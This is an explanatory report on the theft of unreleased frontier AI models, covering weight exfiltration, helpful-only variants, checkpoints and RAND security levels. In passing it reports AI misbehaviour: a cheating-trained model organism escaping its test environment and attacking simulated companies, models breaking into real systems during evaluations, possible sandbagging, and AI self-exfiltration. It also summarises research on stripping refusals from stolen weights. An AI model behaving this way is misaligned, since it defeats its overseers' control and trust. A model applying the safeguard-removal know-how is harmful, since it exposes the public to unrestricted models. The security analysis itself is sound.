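# Theft of Unreleased and Internally Deployed Frontier AI Models

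## What counts as an unreleased model, and what stealing one means

Besides the models it releases to the public, an artificial intelligence developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has newer models that only its own staff can use, versions that lack the usual restrictions, and saved copies from training runs that are still going. All of these are stored as files, which a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or a dishonest employee could try to copy. Frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest level of general capability of their time, cause the most concern.

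The file that matters most contains the model's weights, because whoever copies them has a copy of the model. A large language model is a fixed series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in them. Training sets these numbers, and what the model can do depends on them.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights above all else. Producing equivalent weights independently requires data, algorithms and computing power, and training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has a copy needs only the model's architecture, or how its calculations fit together, and computers to run it on. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated that running the model would cost less than half a US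 cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These figures are from 2024, but weights are still expensive to produce and cheap to use.

### One model from training to release

A hypothetical developer has two models. Model N is public, so anyone can open an account and use it. Model N+1 is stronger, and so far only the developer's staff and internal systems use it.

N+1's weights began as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer's computers worked through an enormous collection of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting the weights so that the model became better at predicting what comes next. A run like this can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Because chips fail, engineers saved copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints. By the end, N+1 had broad knowledge of language, science and programming, but a model at this stage is awkward to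 use because it may respond to a question with more questions.

In post-training, the next stage, the developer trained N+1 on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies and tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. This taught the model to follow instructions. The developer also trained it to refuse harmful requests during this stage.

Trained refusals are a safeguard built into the model's weights. Filters that scan requests and replies for signs of misuse work outside the model, as do account controls, which let the developer limit or ban a user. A thief who copied the weights would get the refusals but not the filters or account controls, which stay on the developer's servers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that an adversary could remove trained safety measures like refusals with further training.

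A public model and a restricted model can share the same weights. Anthropic (2026) described its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "two configurations of a new large language model". Fable 5 is public and runs behind broader blocking filters than Mythos 5, which only invited customers can use. A thief who copied the weights from either product's servers would get the model without these filters.

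Once N+1 worked well enough, the developer gave its own staff access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment and defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which the models must also carry out "privileged tasks" inside the company. A chat window that staff use to draft emails would meet the first definition but perhaps not the second. N+1 meets both because it writes code for the developer's next training run.

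After internal deployment, a developer may choose a restricted release, giving access to selected outside organisations. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. According to Delaney and colleagues, an early version was available inside the company from 24 February 2026, and on 7 April Anthropic announced the model and gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

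The last stage is public release. For N, as for most leading American models, people send requests to the developer's servers through an app or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). They never receive the weights, which are still secret, so copying them would still be theft. Other developers publish their models' weights, and then, as RAND observed, protecting any particular copy no longer has value. N differs from N+1 because the public, including the thief, can already use it. A model's exposure window is the time during which someone could steal its weights but the public cannot use it.

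### Four kinds of unreleased model

Models that have not gone through all of these stages, including many that never will, fall into four groups.

Some unreleased models are finished, and the developer intends to sell them but is still testing them, building safeguards or preparing enough computers to serve customers. OpenAI's Astra was in this position in August 2026. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Astra has since become public.

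A developer may also keep a model for internal work and never sell it. The same Axios article described one that Anthropic called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than the company's top Mythos model. Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work, and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models a developer has by looking at its products.

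Variants without safeguards are another group. The best known is the helpful-only model, which its developer has trained to carry out requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Researchers use such variants to measure what a malicious user could do with a model. Delaney and colleagues cite a trial in which Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview to test how much the model would help people plan virology lab work.

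Checkpoints are the remaining group. A single training run can leave many, ranging from nearly useless early copies to late ones that differ little from the finished model.

These groups overlap, and a model can move between them. A helpful-only checkpoint of N+1 belongs to two of them. N may also have a helpful-only variant, which is unreleased even though N is public. Delaney and colleagues draw a similar boundary. Their term "internal use" covers unreleased models and also public models that run inside the company with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker filters. Mythos Preview is harder to classify because outside organisations could use it, but this report counts it as unreleased because the general public could not.

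### How large the stolen file would be

Suppose that N+1 has one trillion parameters. (A parameter is a single learned number, so this is the count of its weights.) The figure is hypothetical, since the leading developers seldom publish the sizes of their models. Computers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 2,000,000,000,000 bytes, or 2 terabytes

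Engineers often round each weight to 8 bits, or 1 byte, to make a model cheaper to run. This shrinks the file to 1 terabyte. Either version would fit on a portable drive.

Two terabytes is still a lot to move through a network unnoticed. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the 16-bit file would take about four and a half hours. If the developer's hardware limited traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the same file would take 23 days, and the 8-bit file would take half as long. RAND recommends hardware limits of this kind at its higher levels of security, although some of the experts it interviewed thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate use. Others thought they were very useful and compatible with normal work.

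### Theft of weights and other kinds of loss

Stealing weights means making an unauthorised copy, so the developer still has its model and may not notice the theft. The thief can run the copy on their own machines, with no monitoring and no way for the developer to switch it off. Delaney and colleagues call this exfiltration and observe that, unlike misuse inside the company, it puts the model entirely beyond the developer's control. They also consider whether an AI system might exfiltrate its own weights.

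News reports use "model theft" for several other things, and these have different consequences.

People can use a model without authorisation through an account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 case in which a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a password for software). They used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work but took no weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is possible only when the model is still on the developer's servers.

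A thief might also take source code or research secrets. In March 2022 Microsoft confirmed that the hacking group Lapsus$ had stolen some of its source code. RAND lists this among breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security. For an AI developer, the equivalent loss might be its training methods or the architecture of N+1. RAND considers an architecture much harder to protect than weights, because it contains far less information, more employees need to know it, and an engineer can memorise it. These secrets could help a rival train a better model, but the rival would still have to pay for the training.

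Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the other's abilities. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) traced the idea to a 2015 technique that Google researchers designed for image and speech recognition. Toner said one common use today is to make synthetic training data. A company sends many requests to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA said that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

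Sources differ on whether distillation counts as stealing a model. RAND's study covers "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, so its list of 38 ways to attack them includes distillation. For unreleased models, it is useful to separate distillation from weight theft because distillation requires access to the model's outputs. A rival can buy N's outputs with an ordinary account, but it would need an insider's access to query N+1. A copy of N+1's weights would give it the whole model.

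### RAND's five security levels

How hard it would be to copy N+1 depends on who is trying. RAND's study sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and described a security level (SL) to match each. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 should also have every protection from SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Who might attempt it | Examples of what the level adds |
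|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Individual professionals, and capable groups for whom the target is a low priority | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Attempts by crime syndicates or insiders | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
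| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the best of those institutions | The most capable states, in the few operations that matter most to them | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers |

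RAND compiled its lists of protections for five settings, including model training, research and internal deployment, so the scale applies to N+1 as much as to N. RAND warned that the lists are not a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

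The leading developers appear to be around the middle of the scale. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarised that report and Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is a fair reason to doubt the exact placing, but less reason to doubt that the developers are around the middle. Anthropic's own risk report in August had described sophisticated insiders, and states that attack through previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer had adequate safeguards against such attackers. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic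 Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reported the view of Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, that to move up the scale the companies would have to isolate systems, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can reach. Such measures could slow the development of new models.

### Whether a state has already done it

As of early December 2026, no government or developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading developer's unreleased model. The best-known losses of weights, involving models from Meta and Mistral, were leaks. The *Financial Times* report, as Faisal relayed it, treated theft by a state as a possibility.

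The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, and many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. A developer that discovered a theft might have commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet, and a government might not want to reveal how it knew. Without confirmed cases, estimates of the risk have to start from what attackers can do and what they would gain.

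## Models without safeguards kept for research and testing

The developer of N+1 also keeps a helpful-only variant, which almost never refuses a request. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of internal models, counts models without guardrails among the most dangerous that a company holds and proposes stronger default security for them. The extra danger from losing the helpful-only variant rather than ordinary N+1 depends on how easily a thief could remove the refusals from ordinary N+1.

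### Why developers make them

If the developer tests whether N+1 could help someone build a biological weapon, ordinary N+1 will refuse the testers' questions, so they will learn little about what it knows. OpenAI had this problem in 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it was about to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer. OpenAI then trained a version to comply and to be better at biology, and that version scored higher than the human experts.

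Anthropic makes a variant with reduced refusals whenever it tests a production model. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers its models as of February, explains that the variant helps measure the worst case, in which someone has stolen the model or found a highly effective jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards). Anthropic also uses the variant to produce training data for misuse filters and to play users with dangerous knowledge in automated tests. It later included a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in its tests of automated influence campaigns.

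Pre-mitigation models serve a similar purpose. They are versions from before the developer added some or all of the safeguards, so testers can compare the model's behavior with and without them. A pre-mitigation model has not necessarily been trained to comply, and it may still refuse some requests or follow instructions poorly.

### Variants with other purposes

Some variants are more dangerous than a helpful-only model because the developer has also tried to increase their harmful abilities. To find out what a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on biology data and web research, and separately on hacking challenges. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

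Researchers also train models to behave badly so that they can study the behaviour. They call these model organisms, after the animals biologists study in laboratories. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one in the company's large Opus class. Anthropic trained it on 80 sets of tasks in which it could earn a high score by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked simulated companies, and gave advice on building biological weapons when the program grading it would reward this. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly.

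Other variants are for customers with a legitimate reason to ask dangerous questions. OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted cyber defenders through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It trained GPT-5.4-Cyber to have more hacking skill and fewer restrictions. GPT-5.5-Cyber is more permissive but not meant to be much more skilled. Anthropic makes Claude Gov for US national security agencies, whose ordinary work includes questions that a public model might refuse.

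A permissive product can share its weights with a more restricted one, as Mythos 5 does with the public Fable 5. Refusals can also vary within a single model. OpenAI says it trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. In such cases, a thief would have no separate permissive weights to look for.

### What Anthropic's inventory contained

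An appendix to the February risk report sorts all of Anthropic's models into categories. It lists four categories besides the main commercial products and their older versions.

| Category | Use | Ability | Tests for unsafe goals or behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | National security work by people with security clearances, on classified networks | "Presumably similar" to the models underneath, the best of which was Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 version roughly in line with the ordinary one; others unknown |
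| Other fine-tuned models (given further training by Anthropic or its customers) | Limited, generally small-scale | "Presumably similar" to the models underneath, the best of which was Haiku 4.5 | Not evaluated |
| Internal models | Research, producing training data, scoring answers during training | Varied, but none beyond Opus 4.6, then the best public model | Only the most relevant one, the variant with reduced refusals |
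| Small models for narrow purposes | Mainly detecting and preventing misuse | Far below the main products | Not evaluated |

The inventory does not give the number of models in each category. The words "presumably similar" suggest that Anthropic was inferring the abilities of many variants from their parent models. That inference is reasonable for a lightly altered model, but less so for one trained to be better at something dangerous. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that a variant built for a small research project might never go through a full evaluation, because nobody plans to release it. The entry for internal models is already out of date, because it does not cover Model 2, which Axios described in August.

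Even the most relevant variant received only a light assessment, through automated tests of its behaviour. It almost never refused requests, even when its instructions told it to refuse. It was also more lenient when grading other models' harmful behaviour, and slightly more likely to make things up. The variant was much more cooperative than the ordinary model when its instructions said it had already copied its own weights out of the company. Anthropic found little sign of severe or hidden problems. Its main concern was that the model might deliberately underperform in tests, which it acknowledged is hard to test for directly.

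### Who can use them

Far more people can send requests to a permissive model than can copy its weights. In its August account, Anthropic explained that outside cybersecurity evaluators, and some partners with early access, work with models whose safeguards it has reduced. They connect through an API. Someone who broke into an evaluator's systems might therefore gain use of the model for a while, but not its weights. (How attackers might reach the weights themselves is a matter for a later section.)

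In mid-2026, several developers reported that models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Kovacs, in SecurityWeek, linked cases at Anthropic and Meta to the same outside testing firm. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Evaluators should normally cut the test environment off from the internet, keep the API keys outside that environment, and have a monitor that can stop a running test.

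A developer can also widen access by accident. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access and that Anthropic had left the vetting to outside vendors. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off logging.

### How easily a thief could remove refusals

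A stolen copy of ordinary N+1 would come without the filters, so trained refusals would be its only safeguard. Researchers have shown many times that people who hold a model's weights can remove those refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews this work, including a case in which a team undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing.

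That model is old and small by current standards, so larger models are a better guide to N+1. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) tested a model with 320 billion parameters on seven sets of sensitive or harmful requests. The original refused 92% to 100% of the requests in six sets and 51% in the seventh. After a direct edit to the weights, it refused between 8% and 48%, depending on the set. A thief would still meet some refusals, but most of the protection was gone. The edited model also stopped refusing harmless requests that only sounded dangerous.

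*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested whether newer safety training has made refusals harder to remove from models with public weights. Abliteration is a common name for removing refusals by editing the weights directly, without further training. Young took five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer, and gave every model the same nominal search budget. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts. Under one family of methods, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones. Under another method, the range ran from 26 points less to 34 points more. Some newer models were harder to edit, but there was no general trend. Because the search budget was limited, the results provide little evidence about what a patient attacker could do.

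An attacker who has the resources for further training should be able to remove a model's safeguards more fully than one who only edits its weights. OpenAI used further training to bring gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests close to 0%, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that this took only mild adjustment of the training settings.

The evidence closest to N+1 comes from Anthropic's variants. The February report describes both the version with reduced refusals and Claude Gov as lightly fine-tuned production models. A little extra training was therefore enough to remove nearly all refusals from one of the strongest models of the time. A thief would have to replace Anthropic's suitable data, training systems and staff who knew the model, but this is a much smaller job than building the model.

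Developers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained small models to keep refusing even after an attacker edited their weights. After such edits, the models still refused at least 89% of the time. But when the researchers attacked the same models with further training, the refusals had largely disappeared by the first measurement, after eight training steps.

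Proud and Fram also tried to delete an ability, so that removing the model's refusals would not expose it. They used programming in Perl as a harmless substitute for a dangerous skill. In five runs, they reduced the model's Perl ability without much harm to its other skills. After training on only eight examples, all five resulting models regained at least half of the Perl ability they had lost. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to N+1, but they give a developer no reason to rely on deletion.

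Developers could also leave dangerous material out of pretraining. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. More thorough filtering might work better, but it would weaken both ordinary N+1 and its helpful-only variant, since they come from the same pretraining run.

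### What removal does to a model's abilities

A thief who removes the refusals may damage the model. The amount of damage varies a good deal between experiments.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model before and after such an edit on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. The model's average score fell from 0.87 to 0.81. A version the researchers trained further scored 1.41, so a thief with the right training data could raise the score by far more than the edit lowered it.

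Models for military use show a steeper trade-off. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate edit raised answer rates to those of the best general-purpose models but lowered task scores by 1% to 4%. Getting the model to answer 93% of the questions in the main test set lowered scores by an average of 14% on military tasks and 5.6% on general ones. Scores on one general test of truthfulness fell by up to 21.8%, while scores on a test of school mathematics did not change significantly.

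Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may also perform worse after the edit. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four of them on hard mathematics, science and general reasoning, and their scores generally fell. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that the edit also changed models' forecasts on a task that never triggered a refusal. The edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family and 7.4 in another, and used fewer words that express uncertainty. A thief who relied on an edited model for planning might not realise that its judgement had changed.

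OpenAI largely avoided this damage when it retrained gpt-oss, which kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Further training takes more skill and equipment than direct edits, which are mostly automatic, but it seems to leave fewer refusals and do less damage to the model's abilities.

### What the variant saves a thief

A thief who stole the helpful-only variant could use it as soon as they could run it, whereas ordinary N+1 would first need work to remove its safeguards. Nobody has published a measurement of how long that work would take on a stolen frontier model. Judging by how little training Anthropic needed, a competent team could probably finish in days or weeks. It would take longer if the thief had to adapt tools made for public models to N+1's secret architecture, or had to find more computers, because training a model takes more memory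 than running it. The helpful-only variant would also be less likely to have lost ability in the process, because the developer's own specialists would have made it.

The thieves most likely to succeed gain the least from stealing a variant without safeguards. Anthropic's February report excluded states, sophisticated insiders and about ten other groups with state-level resources from the scope of its protections. A state that can steal N+1 can very likely find people to retrain it to remove its safeguards. The variant would be valuable mainly if the state wanted to use the model immediately, for instance to attack software before its makers fixed the flaws.

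Criminal or terrorist groups without machine-learning staff would benefit more, but they are less able to carry out the theft. They would more likely get the model from someone else, such as an insider who sold it or a hacker who put it online. Hadley (2026) stresses in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on terrorist misuse of AI, that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A public leak of the helpful-only variant would immediately give an unrestricted model to every recipient with enough computing power. If ordinary N+1 leaked instead, its safeguards might not delay them for long, because people already publish many edited versions of open models and somebody would probably do the same with N+1.

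A model's underlying strength usually matters more than whether it refuses. OpenAI's experiment allows a rough comparison. Even after specialised biology training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, on all but one of the company's internal biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. The two were about equal on separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio. A thief who knows how to remove refusals should therefore prefer the ordinary N+1 to a helpful-only version of the weaker N.

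The claim that these are the worst models to lose is most convincing for a version of N+1 that the developer has trained to be as dangerous as possible. A thief would gain skills that ordinary N+1 lacks and benefit from expert data and perhaps millions of dollars of computing. Wallace and colleagues thought a novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of their biology data. A model organism would be much less attractive to a thief, since a model trained to cheat may also do so when the thief uses it.

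Each variant can be stolen for as long as a copy exists. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, points out that a developer can end the risks of using any trained model internally by stopping that use, but the weights can still be stolen. If a little training is enough to recreate a helpful-only model, its developer could delete the variant after each round of tests and lose little.

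## Partly trained models and checkpoints

Checkpoints are harder to do without than helpful-only variants because a developer needs them throughout training. If training N+1 takes months, the developer will hold copies of the unfinished model for all of that time.

### What a checkpoint holds

Besides the weights, a checkpoint often includes the optimizer state, which lets the developer resume training smoothly. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the weights at each step, and the most common one, Adam, relies on running averages that it keeps for every weight.

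*FastPersist* (2024), a paper on saving checkpoints faster, counts 2 bytes per parameter for the model and 12 for the optimizer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) breaks the 12 down into a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For N+1, with its hypothetical trillion parameters:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × (2 + 12) bytes = 14 terabytes

Over a one-gigabit connection, the full checkpoint would take about 31 hours to copy, compared with four and a half for the weights alone.

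A thief could leave the optimizer state behind and still train the stolen model further. Public weights normally come without optimizer state, and companies train them further with a fresh optimizer. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes the optimizer state as essential for restarting training, which is true for a developer who wants an interrupted run to continue as if it had never stopped. Its absence would matter most to a thief who wanted to finish the pretraining.

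### Why there are so many copies

Machines crashed twice a day while Meta trained OPT and eight times a day while it trained Llama 3.1, according to *BitSnap* (2025). Developers typically save a checkpoint every few hundred steps, so they lose only the work since the last save when a machine crashes. The first stage of pretraining for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lasted about 1.4 million steps, judging by the checkpoints listed in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Saving every 500 steps would have produced about 2,800 checkpoints. A developer would probably delete most of these but may keep many for research. Pythia, an older family of open models, has 154 public checkpoints per model, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026).

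Copies spread because several teams need the model before it is finished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes post-training as alternating between training techniques and tests until the model meets its specifications. Each attempt starts from a copy of a checkpoint. Other work may begin even earlier. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, took a checkpoint from the middle of a run while training its Composer 2 model and used it to develop extra layers that make the model faster. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this as part of the normal process. Leading developers do not publish how many copies they hold, but N+1's developer would probably have copies of the base model (the model at the end of pretraining) wherever its teams run experiments.

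### Four thefts from the N+1 run

| When the thief copies N+1 | What it can do at once | Training still missing | What the thief would have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through pretraining | Continue a piece of text, and do simple tasks after seeing examples | The rest of pretraining and all post-training | An enormous collection of data, thousands of chips for weeks or months, and engineers who can keep a large run stable |
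| At the end of pretraining | Draw on broad knowledge, but follow instructions unreliably | All post-training | Example answers, practice tasks with a way to score them, chips, and post-training specialists |
| Midway through reinforcement learning | Follow instructions, reason at length and write code, perhaps unevenly | The later practice, and sometimes a step that combines several models | More practice tasks and chips, or nothing if the model is already good enough |
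| When training is complete | Everything N+1 can do | None | Only the chips and software to run it |

Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's systems reward good results.

The halfway checkpoint would be weaker than its share of the training suggests. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken 20 billion and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models that had completed runs of 20 billion and 40 billion tokens. The checkpoints did worse on general tasks and mathematical reasoning. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, which lets it settle, and an interrupted run has not reached that point. A thief could probably recover some of the difference with a short finishing run. The model would still lack midtraining, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*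 (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Developers often use it to add more code, mathematics and examples of instructions.

Going straight to reinforcement learning would not make up for the missing pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested different ways of dividing a fixed computing budget between the two. With small budgets, using nearly all the computation for pretraining gave the best results. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. N+1 is 50,000 times larger, so these percentages may not apply to it, but Cursor also found that the results of reinforcement learning depended on pretraining in a 30-billion-parameter model. It gave three versions of the model different amounts of extra pretraining and then the same reinforcement learning.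 The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards.

At the end of pretraining, N+1 would have no trained refusals for the thief to remove. The thief could quickly teach it to hold a conversation by training it on answers bought from N or generated by an open model. Teaching it to do long tasks, such as finding a flaw in a large program, would probably require reinforcement learning.

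A checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning could be useful immediately. Cursor says on its *Composer* page that it trains the model on real users' interactions and ships an improved checkpoint several times a day. However, a stolen checkpoint might be strong in only one domain. To make its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate experts in different domains and then combined them through distillation. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists the latest GPT models among others made this way. If N+1's developer used the same method, a thief might get a copy that was excellent at programming and mediocre at everything else, which would be enough for someone who wanted to attack software.

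Whether a partly trained checkpoint refuses harmful requests depends on the order of its training stages. Post-training for Apertus 1.5, an open model, ends with an alignment stage after reinforcement learning, while Olmo 2's ends with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, as *Represented but misread* (2026) describes.

### How computing power divides between the stages

According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), the larger version of Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to reach the point where its reasoning and conversational versions split, including a first round of post-training. The rest of the reasoning version's training took about 97,000 GPU-hours. Someone who stole the model at the split would have avoided 92% of the computing for the reasoning version's final run.

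At the leading companies, the balance appears to have reversed. Lambert presents an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing use between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. The total includes experiments and serving customers, so these shares are not the split within a single model's training.

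Composer 2.5 is a better guide to how computing is divided in training a single model. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor says that 85% of the total computing went into its own additional training and the rest into Kimi K2.5.

As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, stealing an early checkpoint saves the thief less work. A copy stolen halfway through pretraining would contain 45% of the work of training N+1 if pretraining accounted for 90% of the total, but only 7.5% if it accounted for 15%. In the second case, a thief with the complete base model would still have to do the other 85%.

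The remaining work also takes more compute than its final run suggests, because a team has to find out what works. Morrison and colleagues report that development, including experiments and failed runs, took 68.5% of Olmo 3's pretraining compute and 91% to 93% of its reinforcement learning compute. When development is included, pretraining accounts for somewhat less than half of the project's total compute. A thief who steals a base model benefits from the pretraining experiments but would have to repeat many of the post-training experiments.

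Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5% to 20% of chips' peak speed, and pretraining at 15% to 35%. Most of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at tasks. For Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, generating them used 87% of the energy in the later post-training, and the attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

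### Whether the base model is most of the prize

The argument that a base model is worth stealing rests partly on its cost, which is now a less convincing reason, and partly on how much a developer can build on it. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months improved its models through post-training alone. A thief who took that base in 2024 would have had the foundation of OpenAI's leading models well into 2025. But the thief would not have had o3, and the stolen file would not have contained the method for making it.

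How useful a stolen base model would be depends largely on whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes a model use the ones it has more reliably. Researchers test this by giving a model several attempts at each problem and counting a success if any attempt is right. If training raises the average score but not this best-of-several score, the base model could already find the answers, and a thief might get them by trying repeatedly and checking the results. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, extra reinforcement learning barely changed the larger models' best-of-16 scores, and sometimes lowered them slightly. Cursor saw both average and best-of-several scores rise throughout Composer 2's training. Composer 2 is the closer comparison for N+1 because it has about a trillion parameters and was trained on long programming tasks. Cursor's result suggests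 that a base model would lack some of the finished model's abilities, however often the thief tried.

Outsiders can supply much of the training that a partly trained model lacks. Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on a test of programming in several languages, compared with 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 77.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a case closer to theft midway through reinforcement learning. The company, which makes programming agents, started from Kimi K3, an open model that had already been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, and raised its scores by 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. The resulting model, SWE-2, came within one point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on one programming test. That success did not carry over to Terminal-Bench 4, where SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Post-training may not explain the whole gap,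 because the starting models differed.

Both companies had specialist staff, and Cursor could also learn from its users' work. Thieves without these would have to buy or build practice tasks. SemiAnalysis analysts put the price of a single high-quality programming task at more than $10,000, according to 许's article *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Willison quotes Cursor as saying that an earlier version of Composer needed hundreds of thousands of simulated coding environments running at once. Lambert thinks complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of reach for most groups, much as pretraining had done by early 2023.

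Base models may be getting cheaper to produce. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model at predicting unseen text with about one-fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $0.5 million. A rival with methods this efficient would have less reason to steal a base model, unless N+1's was much better than the open ones.

The base model is very valuable to a well-funded AI company, or to a state that can enlist one, because the company already has the staff, training tasks and chips to continue training it. A criminal group would get little from it that a good open model could not provide. Either kind of thief would gain more from a checkpoint taken late in reinforcement learning, and that checkpoint's advantage over the base model grows as developers put more of their computing into that stage.

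### What a series of checkpoints could reveal

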